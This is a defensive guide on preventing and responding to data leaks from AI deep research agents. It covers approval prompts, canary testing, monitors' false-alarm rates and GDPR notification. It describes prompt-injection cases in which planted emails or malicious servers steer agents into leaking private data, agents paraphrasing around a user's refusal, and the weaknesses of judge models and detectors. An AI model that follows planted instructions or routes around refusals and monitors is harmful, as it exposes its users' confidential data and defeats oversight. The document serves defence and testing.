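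According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. The last fix came on 15 November, so at least one flaw stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft knew about it. Cato says it isn't aware of any affected customers, and that Microsoft has made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from this criticism, but the three new routes found in one investigation support it.

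The published accounts describe ordinary Copilot requests and don't cover whether the attacks worked in Researcher, Microsoft's deep research agent. A company that uses Researcher should ask Microsoft whether they did.

Customers can't find or close routes like these themselves. They can turn off features that a research task doesn't need, such as running code or creating documents, wherever the product allows it. They can also ask the vendor which of its services will open an address the chatbot has written, as Bing and Microsoft's document software did, and whether each one applies the same checks as the chatbot's web tool.

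## Deciding when to ask the user for confirmation

Software can't always determine what may leave the company. For example, the analyst may be the only one who knows whether it matters that the rating firm learns of the company's interest in Norvane. With a confirmation, the agent asks the user to allow a specific action before carrying it out. But people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, so the approver has to choose carefully when the agent should ask.

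### Four moments to ask

| Moment | What the user knows | What a refusal can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Linking a service | The service, the account and the permissions | Every leak from or to that service |
| Approving the research plan | The question, the planned steps and the available sources | Leaks that involve a source the task doesn't need |
| Before a tool call | The exact request, if the prompt shows it | A leak in that request |
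| Before opening a link in the report | The address | A leak through that address |

Users link a service before they ask a question, so they can't yet judge what the agent will read or send. According to OpenAI, an administrator approving Microsoft permissions for ChatGPT has to accept or cancel the whole request, with no separate checkboxes. Anyone adding a custom MCP server has to accept a general risk warning. These decisions apply to every later run until someone changes them.

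The best time for the user to choose sources is while reviewing the research plan, because the agent hasn't yet read anything private. In ChatGPT, the user can limit web research to named sites at this point. OpenAI says the limit only works if the user leaves off the option that also allows a full web search. Coursera's *What Is ChatGPT Deep Research?* says Gemini Deep Research also begins with a plan. Leaving out one source at this stage would have prevented the leak in Rehberger's test.

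A plan can't show queries that depend on what the agent reads later. For example, "Find alternative suppliers" looks harmless in a plan, but the agent adds the March date to the query only after it has read the memo.

Of the four options, only a prompt before a tool call can show the user the exact query before the chatbot sends it. But someone then has to stay at the screen, perhaps for tens of minutes, which removes much of the benefit of deep research.

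Any leak through a search has already happened by the time the report is ready. A warning then can still stop a leak through a link, but not one through an image that loads automatically. Users can download the report as a Word or PDF file, and a colleague who opens that file probably won't see ChatGPT's warning.

### Should the agent ask before it reads?

OpenAI gives developers inconsistent advice about when to ask for approval. By default, it asks for approval before each call that sends data to an MCP server the developer has connected. But it made an exception for its two deep research models because the `search` and `fetch` tools only read data, even though it also warns that a search can leak a customer record.

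There are good reasons to turn approval off. Reading doesn't change any records, so there is nothing to undo. If the company runs the server itself, the query goes to a system that already holds the data. A fetch request contains only a document identifier, so a reviewer can learn very little from it. OpenAI recommends running these tasks in the background because they take so long. An approval request would hold up the work until someone answered.

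The argument for asking is that a query to another company's server sends information to that company. OpenAI describes how a malicious server could return no results and tell the model to include all the customer's details in its next search. This could happen even if the server offered only a search tool, but a user who saw the second query before it was sent would probably stop it.

Turning approval on wouldn't have stopped the sales-lead leak in OpenAI's guide, because the setting covers only MCP calls. The user would have approved a harmless fetch of the customer record and never seen the web search that leaked it.

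It therefore makes more sense to base the decision to ask for confirmation on who receives the request than on whether the tool reads or writes. In the supplier brief, the analyst doesn't need to approve each search of the company's document store, but might well want to see what goes to the rating firm or the search provider.

### What current models require

The rule that approval must be off applied to o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research. OpenAI has since shut down both models, according to its *Deprecations* page, but its guide still included the rule in August 2026. The rule may matter a little longer to customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where o3-deep-research retires on 26 December 2026, according to the model's page in a third-party tracker (*o3-deep-research*).

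For current models, developers can choose. OpenAI's MCP guide, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples, keeps approval on by default and lets developers skip it for selected tools or a whole server. OpenAI's examples suggest two different tests for when to skip it:

- In its guide to building servers, OpenAI skips approval for `search` and `fetch` because they are read-only.
- In the MCP guide, OpenAI skips approval for a search of its public documentation, but advises developers to use approvals when they share sensitive data.

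The second test is better for research. The rating firm's server could pass the first because it only looks things up, but it fails the second once the agent has read the memo. An approver should also check whether the company's developers copied the first example, because if they did, they would have copied its approval setting too.

ChatGPT users don't set this parameter. OpenAI gives them up to four settings for connected apps:

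- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** it reads without asking, but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it carries out low-risk actions automatically, and may ask about or refuse others.
- **Allow all actions:** it doesn't ask. The standard workspace-wide menu doesn't offer this setting.

Administrators can set a default for the workspace and override it for individual supported apps. In a managed workspace, employees can't choose "Always allow" on an approval prompt to stop later prompts.

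"Allow read actions" has the same weakness as the old developer rule, since a query to the rating firm counts as a read. "Always ask" is safer for that server. OpenAI doesn't explain how "Always ask" works during a deep research run, so the approver should try it before relying on it. The setting applies only to apps, so for web searches the user depends on Safe Url.

### What a useful prompt shows

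A prompt that only asks "Allow this tool?" gives the analyst almost nothing to judge. Web search is part of the job, so the analyst will say yes. To make an informed decision, the analyst needs to see exactly what data the agent would send, to whom and why.

OpenAI's warning about unverified links is much better than a prompt that only asks whether to continue, because it shows the address, explains that the link isn't verified and warns that the link may share information from the conversation. The user still has to find the private information in the address, which is hard if the agent has encoded it.

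OpenAI says that when Safe Url detects a possible leak and doesn't block it, ChatGPT shows the user the information it would send and asks for confirmation. That makes a price or a name easy to spot. OpenAI doesn't mention whether the confirmation request also shows the recipient or the agent's reason for sending the information.

The reason given in a confirmation prompt shouldn't come from the agent alone. In ShadowLeak, the planted email described the attacker's server as a compliance service. If the agent repeated that description in the prompt, it would help the attacker. Software should instead show what the user originally asked for and which source the data came from.

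For the Norvane search, a useful prompt could read:

> Send this query to the web search provider?
>
> "alternatives to Norvane temperature loggers, switch before March termination"
>
> "March termination" comes from the operations memo. Your request was to compare suppliers.
>
> Search without these words / Send as written / Don't search

The first option lets the research continue without the private fact. A plain yes-or-no choice encourages people to say yes, because refusing may leave a gap in the report.

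*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a prompt matters with 80 volunteers, each of whom saw one of four types of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
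|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence seemed to help too, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last version than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

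Seeing the exact request may not be enough to decide whether to approve it. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to know what went into the file. Similarly, someone who approves web queries one at a time may miss what they reveal together.

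Even with the best prompt, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either of the two most detailed prompts. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably made participants more suspicious than an analyst who has seen a hundred harmless requests would be.

### When other products ask

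Anthropic's best-documented confirmation prompts are in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It could generally read files without asking, according to Mboizi's *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (2026). OpenAI separated reading from writing in the same way for deep research, and Claude Code's version has the same weakness.

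Anthropic made auto mode, in which software reviews the actions instead, the default for Pro, Max and Team users in August 2026.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, lets users approve an action once or give broader permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). OpenAI's Codex does the same. Session-long approval is risky in research because the run changes after the user gives approval. An analyst might allow web search for the session while the agent is looking up public prices, and the permission would still apply after the agent had read the memo.

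*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a narrower option called ConLeash, which reuses an approval only while later calls stay within set limits on the tool and its inputs. This suits a request such as "fetch any file in the Norvane folder", but it suits web searches less well because a simple limit on the input can't separate ordinary phrases from paraphrases of the memo.

These examples come mostly from coding agents, so they don't show when Claude's Research, Gemini Deep Research or Microsoft's Researcher will ask for confirmation. Gemini's plan lets the user review the task, but not the later queries. An approver can test when a tool asks by running a harmless trial with a made-up document and the web.

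### What happens when people see too many prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic had already noted in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

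Hyrax, a software website, reports on Anthropic's comparison of human and automatic review. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer caught 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing manual prompts, so it had an interest in the result. Shell commands are also harder to read than search queries. But the drop within a session is a serious concern for research, where a single run can easily make 50 calls.

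Users also rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans. They may have wanted a different approach, but the figure suggests that people read a plan more carefully than another prompt. That is a good reason to settle the choice of sources at the planning stage.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed choice.

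Showing fewer prompts may not be enough to make people careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

Yan compared three arrangements:

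| Who decided when to ask | Average prompts | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model chose which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The model asked users to confirm all seven unrequested actions, but they still approved almost half of them, so asking for confirmation at the right time doesn't guarantee that users will make a good decision.

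The users' own rules worked worst. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. For reading private messages, the approval rate was 73.9%, compared with 35.3% when the agent asked about everything. The size of the gap is uncertain because some people joined the rules group after random assignment had ended, and only actions under an "ask" rule reached the user. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, so user satisfaction is a poor test of a confirmation prompt.

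### Asking 60 times or three times

Suppose a supplier brief takes 60 tool calls and the analyst spends 15 seconds approving each one. The approvals take 60 × 15 = 900 seconds, or 15 minutes. If only 3 calls need approval, the analyst spends 45 seconds. A more informative prompt may take 33 seconds, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but three of those still take less than two minutes.

The shorter version depends on software choosing the right three calls. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions.

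Their results allow a rough comparison. With a short description, people refused 45.0% of unsafe requests. With the best prompt, they refused 75.8%. If people saw that prompt only when the monitor raised an alarm, the share of unsafe requests stopped would be:

0.892 × 0.758 ≈ 0.68, or 68%

Asking the user about fewer calls therefore works better here, as long as the monitor catches at least 59% of violations (0.450 ÷ 0.758 ≈ 0.59). The figures come from separate tests on office tasks, so they don't predict results in deep research. A monitor that mostly looks for names and numbers could catch fewer than 59% of violations when secrets are paraphrased.

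False alarms are also a problem when leaks are rare. At the monitor's rate of 5 false alarms per 120 harmless calls, a run with 60 harmless calls would produce 2.5 false alarms. If only one run in 20 contained a leaking call, the analyst would see about 50 false alarms over those 20 runs. The monitor would have an 89% chance of flagging the real leak, but the analyst may well have stopped reading the alerts by then.

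Software should therefore block the clear cases without asking. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor this way with one agent, the agent did something unauthorised in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and still completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. In that test, the software also blocked actions it couldn't assess. The researchers suggest sending those to a person, with a note on what is missing, because human judgment is more useful there.

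### Which calls to allow, ask about or block

A company can apply these rules in order:

1. **Block** a call if it would reveal a listed secret to someone who isn't allowed to know it, or if it contains text that a person can't read, such as encoded data.
2. **Ask** if the call would give someone outside the company any other information from a private source, or if the software can't tell where the information came from.
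3. **Allow** the rest. This covers searches of the company's own sources and web queries that someone who had never seen its files could have written.

The company should list its secrets before the run. Yan's results suggest that users who can postpone the decision often will, then approve the request when it comes. For the supplier brief, the list would include the planned termination, the month it takes effect and the prices the company pays.

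| Call in the supplier brief | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the document store for "Norvane contract renewal" | Allow | The query stays with a provider that already holds the documents |
| Search the web for "temperature logger prices" | Allow | Anyone could have written the query |
| Ask the rating firm about the subcontractor named in Norvane's email | Ask | The name is private, but the analyst may be free to share it |
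| Search the web for loggers "before March termination" | Block | It reveals the termination and its date |
| Search the customer database with a quote from the memo | Block | The database administrators aren't allowed to read the memo |
| Open an address that contains a long encoded string | Block | The analyst can't tell what it would send |
| Open a link in the report that ChatGPT can't verify | Ask | The analyst can check the full address and look for another source |

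If nobody answers a confirmation prompt, the agent should skip the search and list it as skipped in its report. The analyst can then review several skipped searches together.

When a user refuses a search, the refusal also has to cover the information in the query, not just its wording. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. If the analyst stops a search for loggers "before March termination", the agent might try "loggers available by the end of winter", which reveals similar timing.

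A company that builds its own agent can put these rules in the software that handles tool calls. In ChatGPT, the analyst can set the rating firm's app to "Always ask", but the app settings can't apply these rules to web searches, so the analyst has to keep the memo out of any run that can search the web.

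## Testing the setup, watching runs and responding to a leak

A wrong role or a forgotten app doesn't produce an error message, so a company should test its setup before staff rely on it. The tester puts made-up records in each private source, runs typical research tasks, and searches every outgoing request for text from those records.

### Placing marked records

A marked record, also called a canary, contains text that appears nowhere else. If that text turns up in a web query, it must have come from the record.

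*ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether models reveal private examples from their prompts, uses three kinds of mark: random strings, rare words and false facts. Random strings are the easiest to find, but a research agent has little reason to search the web for one, so testing with them alone would make the setup look safer than it is. A made-up company name is better, because an agent preparing a supplier brief may well look the company up. A false fact, such as a contract's end date, can show whether the agent reveals information by paraphrasing it.

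For the supplier brief, the marks could be:

| Private source | Marked record | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A message about a made-up subcontractor | "Brintola Freight" |
| Document store | A memo about dropping a made-up supplier on 19 March | "Quenvara", or any hint of the date |
| Customer database | A made-up customer with an unusual order value | "Oskelund Dairies", or 48,317 |

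Each source has its own marks, so a match also shows which source leaked. The tester should first check that no real firm uses the names.

The marks should be plain text. Some canary files alert their owner by contacting a server when someone opens them, but *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) warns that these fail when a service strips active content, as chatbots typically do. Marks hidden in a document's formatting usually disappear when software extracts the text.

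It's safest to test with an account that has the analysts' role, apps and settings but only made-up data. Otherwise, the test itself could leak real data.

### Running the test

The company connects its own MCP server in place of the rating firm's and logs every query, as Rehberger did. Its server should return believable results, or the agent may stop using it.

This server can't record web searches, so the tester has to get those records from the chatbot provider. Each OpenAI API response lists the web searches, MCP calls, file searches and code executions. In ChatGPT, the activity pane shows which tools the agent used and what it sent them, though Embrace The Red says this is only approximate.

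The test needs three sets of runs:

1. **Control runs.** The tester asks the agent to look up a marked name on the logging server and on the web. If the name doesn't appear in both records, the logging is incomplete, and a clean result in the other runs would prove nothing.
2. **Ordinary runs.** The agent does typical research tasks, with no planted instructions anywhere. These show accidental leaks.
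3. **Runs with planted instructions.** A test email asks the agent to include a marked name in a query to the logging server. This is harmless because the data is made up and the company owns the server.

A run counts as a trial only if the agent opened a marked record, since it can't leak something it never read.

The tester then searches the outgoing requests for the marks. An exact search should ignore capital letters and extra spaces. To catch altered copies, *AgentFairBench* (2026), which uses a mark to detect leaked test questions, also compares the mark with every stretch of text of the same length:

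Similarity = 1 − (single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

If the agent writes "Quenvera" instead of "Quenvara", the similarity is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, close enough for a person to check.

Neither search finds paraphrased information. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found 88 samples that leaked private text word for word and another 12 that leaked useful content without any exact match. *AgentLeak* (2026) adds two more searches, one for known formats such as card numbers and one that uses a language model to look for the same information in different words. On English test data, the model missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of harmless cases.

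For an acceptance test, a person can probably read every request sent outside the company. If 100 runs send 20 requests each, reading all 2,000 at five seconds each takes less than three hours. The reader should go through each run in order, because *MosaicLeaks* showed that queries that look harmless individually can together leak information.

### What a clean result proves

If each run has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

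*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a leak | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A company with 500 research runs a day could therefore pass a 100-run test and still have up to 15 leaking runs a day. If one of the 100 runs leaks, the limit rises to about 4.7%, but finding the cause of the leak is more useful than knowing the new limit. After fixing the cause, the tester should restart the count.

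The formula assumes independent runs. Ten tasks repeated ten times each are weaker evidence than 100 different tasks, because a task that is safe once will probably be safe again. The test of Claude Code in which 720 attacks failed had this problem, since Anthropic describes it as 72 scenarios run ten times each. With 720 independent attacks, the limit would be about 0.4%. If the ten repeats of each scenario always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4.1%. Each run should also start in a new chat with memory off, so that one run can't affect the next.

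A clean result is weak evidence that the setup will resist new attacks. The tester plants one email and puts little effort into making it work, whereas Radware rewrote its email until it succeeded. The result also applies only to the model, settings and tasks tested, so the company should repeat the test when the provider changes the model or an administrator adds an app.

Afterwards, the tester has to delete the planted instructions because they can affect later runs, as a forgotten test ticket did in one of Rehberger's. The marked records can stay if they won't confuse staff, so the company can keep searching its logs for them.

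### What to record and where to find it

For each tool call, the company needs the time, the user, the tool, the recipient and the complete arguments (the values the agent sent). It also needs a list of the records the agent opened.

A summary such as "searched supplier ratings" isn't enough, because a valid tool call can still contain private data. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a model had to prepare a product offer for a made-up customer. It was given a memo with a false statement that the offer required the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. In half of the 120 sessions, the model put at least one of these in an otherwise valid tool call. Strict privacy instructions reduced the share from 66.7% to 26.7%. The experiment captured the calls without sending any data, but users of a real product that shows only the final answer would not see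 the disclosure.

How long records last depends on the product:

| Record | Who can get it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls through OpenAI's API | Developers who turn on storage | 30 days, unless the company has Zero Data Retention |
| ChatGPT compliance logs | Enterprise and Edu administrators | 30 days |
| The company's own MCP server log | The company | As long as it likes |

OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), updated in December 2025, describes the compliance logs as files that cannot be altered and are available within minutes. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, a guide to copying the logs into a company's own database, lists separate tables for apps, app authorisations, conversation messages and memory. The control runs will show whether these tables include the web searches from a deep research run.

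Thirty days of logs is too little for investigating most published flaws. The ReLeak flaws became public in December 2026, more than four months after researchers first reported them to Microsoft. A customer with only 30 days of logs couldn't have checked whether anyone had exploited the flaws in August, while six months of logs would have covered that period. OpenAI advises customers who want longer retention to download the logs continuously. Exports set up before March 2026 need checking, because OpenAI replaced the old source of conversation logs that month and scheduled its removal for June.

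These logs contain whatever the agent leaked, so only a few people should be able to read them.

Even complete customer logs can miss a service-side leak, because the data never crosses the company's network. The linked service's access log may show that the chatbot opened an email, but not where the text went next. The provider's list of tool calls may not show this either if one of the provider's background services sent the data, as happened with documents in ReLeak. The company then has to ask for the provider's records of outgoing requests.

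### Format rules on tool arguments

OpenAI recommends checking tool arguments against a fixed format, so that the agent can't send arbitrary text. If document IDs are always "DOC-" followed by six digits, software can reject any `fetch` request that contains something else. A rule for web searches could limit query length and reject encoded text or code. That would stop the sales-lead attack in OpenAI's guide, where the agent put a whole customer record in a search query.

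A rule like this gives the same result every time, and planted text can't create an exception. But it checks an argument's format, not its meaning. The Norvane query about a March termination has a normal format, so no practical format rule would reject it. The customer's age and occupation in the study by Dong and colleagues also fitted the tool's format.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found the same weakness in a test of errors rather than data theft. In 374 runs, tool calls were given wrong but correctly formatted values. A rule-based check flagged 3.2% of these runs and 3.5% of the same tasks without the errors, so it did not detect the errors.

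Format rules work best when a tool needs very little information. If the rating firm's server only has to look up suppliers, the company can replace the free-text query with a choice from its list of approved suppliers. The agent can then reveal which supplier it is looking up, but not why.

### A second model that judges each call

OpenAI's sample prompt has a second model check each call and return "block" or "allow" with a reason of three to seven words. The prompt doesn't include the user's request or a list of the company's secrets, so the model can't identify the March date as private. A company that uses the prompt should add both.

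Anthropic published error rates for the model that judges actions in Claude Code. It first runs a fast check that blocks anything doubtful, then a slower one that reconsiders what the first check blocked:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Sample size | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

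The slower check removes most of the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

These figures are from March 2026. Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to strengthen the check, and the check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

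Anthropic's judge receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could be misleading, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions. This protects the judge, but its input often doesn't show where a piece of information came from. In the supplier brief, the input wouldn't show that "March termination" came from the memo. Software that tracks the source of each piece of data can fill that gap, as can a list of secrets in the judge's instructions.

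### Why a 2% false-alarm rate means 600 alarms a day

Suppose a company has 500 research runs a day with 60 tool calls each, and its monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless calls. Almost all calls are harmless, so the number of false alarms is about:

500 × 60 × 0.02 = 600 a day

At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 20 hours. If five calls a day really leak data and the monitor catches all five, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. Other false-alarm rates give these results:

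| False alarms per call | False alarms a day | Runs with at least one | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 2,550 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 600 | 70% | 0.8% |
| 0.4% | 120 | 21% | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 6% | 14% |

Even at 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured with both checks, 24 out of 25 alarms would be false.

Published tests tend to hide this problem because they contain far more attacks than real use does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. They then calculated how AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, would perform if attackers took over 2% of runs. AlignmentCheck asks a language model whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. Here it judged whole runs after they had finished:

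| Model behind the monitor | Test set | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false-alarm rate was about eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo. This is probably partly because AgentDrift is synthetic and includes harmless runs that are meant to look suspicious. Since a monitor's false-alarm rate on a published test may not match its rate in a company's own setup, the company can measure it on its own ordinary test runs, which contain no attacks.

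Some detectors did much worse on unfamiliar data. One trained on AgentDrift separated hijacked runs from harmless ones almost perfectly on that dataset, but did no better than chance on AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues think it had learned the typical wording of AgentDrift's test data rather than how a hijacked agent behaves.

Filters that scan what the agent reads vary just as widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 of them on harmless tool results and found false-alarm rates from zero to over 90%. One filter, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the harmless results in AgentDojo, including a message that confirmed a password change. Because a task involves several results, the filter would have interrupted 59.8% of tasks.

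A company can reduce alarms without buying a better monitor. If only 20 of the 60 calls in a run go outside the company, checking only those calls cuts false alarms from 600 to 200. Grouping those 200 by run would leave about 166 runs to review.

Anthropic avoids most human review by letting the agent continue after a block. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one retry, and Claude Code brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Letting the agent continue is less safe for research, because an agent that can't send a query may try a paraphrase. Repeated blocks involving the same private fact are a good reason to stop the run.

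Someone should also read a few randomly chosen runs that raised no alarm. Otherwise, the company won't learn what its monitor misses.

### What to do after a leak

The first steps stop further loss, and the later ones establish what happened:

1. **Stop the run.** An administrator should also look for scheduled agents that nobody recognises, like the one in AgentForger. If other staff may be at risk, the administrator can put them in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and turn off risky apps.
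2. **Revoke the connector's authorisation.** The user disconnects the account in the chatbot, and an administrator revokes the permission in the linked service. Changing the user's role instead may be too slow.
3. **Preserve the logs.** The company exports the provider's logs, its own server logs and the linked service's access records. It also copies the chat, the report, the stored memories and any suspicious email or file before anyone deletes them.
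4. **Replace exposed credentials.** This includes every password and key in any record the agent opened, even if none appears in a logged query, because the agent may have encoded it. The old ones must stop working, and their owners should check whether anyone has used them.
5. **Clear planted memories and content.** As ZombieAgent showed, closing the chat isn't enough. Someone has to delete the planted instructions from the chatbot's memory, and an administrator should search other employees' mailboxes for the same email.
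6. **Establish which records the agent read.** The log of opened documents is the best evidence. If it's incomplete, the company has to assume that the agent read everything the account could open. For the supplier brief, that would be 247 records with the narrow research account, but 113,500 with the analyst's usual access.
7. **Notify the people who need to know.** They may include the chatbot provider, business partners, a data-protection authority and the people whose data leaked.

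Notification is the last step because it depends on the others, but it has to start before they're all finished. The company should tell the provider early, since the provider may be the only one with records of a service-side leak.

A company can use a marked record to practise responding to a leak. One person announces that the record's name, "Brintola Freight", has appeared in an outside query, and the others try to find out which run sent it and what else the agent opened. If they can't do this within a day, they would have trouble meeting a legal deadline in a real leak.

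### The GDPR's 72-hour rule

The GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, can require a company to report a leak within 72 hours, but only if the leak involves personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a guide to the reporting rules, defines a breach as a security failure that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of such data, so a breach can happen without an attacker.

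According to GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must notify the authority of a breach "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to notify if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A controller that takes longer than 72 hours must give reasons.

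The time limit starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, not when the data leaked. If it becomes aware at 10:00 on a Friday, it has until about 10:00 on Monday.

A chatbot provider that handles personal data on the company's behalf is usually a processor. A processor must tell the controller, in this case the company, about a breach without undue delay, but the 72-hour limit doesn't apply to that message. The company should therefore give the provider the address of someone who reads such messages promptly.

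According to *Notification of data breaches*, from Greece's data-protection authority (HDPA), a notification covers the nature, scope, cause and consequences of the breach, the categories of people affected, and what the company has done about it. The company can send what it knows first and the rest later, so it shouldn't wait for a complete list of records. If the risk to the people affected is high, the company generally has to tell them as well.

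The duty to notify depends on what leaked:

| Leak | What the GDPR requires |
|---|---|
| The date when Norvane's contract ends | Nothing, if the query contains no personal data |
| A customer contact's name in a web search | The company assesses the risk, and notifies the authority unless harm is unlikely |
| An employee's name and home address, sent to an attacker | Very probably notification of the authority, and of the employee if the risk is high |

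The company must document every personal data breach, including those it doesn't have to report. Contracts and other laws may require notification too, even when no personal data has leaked.

The 72-hour rule may change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can start only once its members agree their own position. Companies have to follow the existing rule until a new law takes effect.
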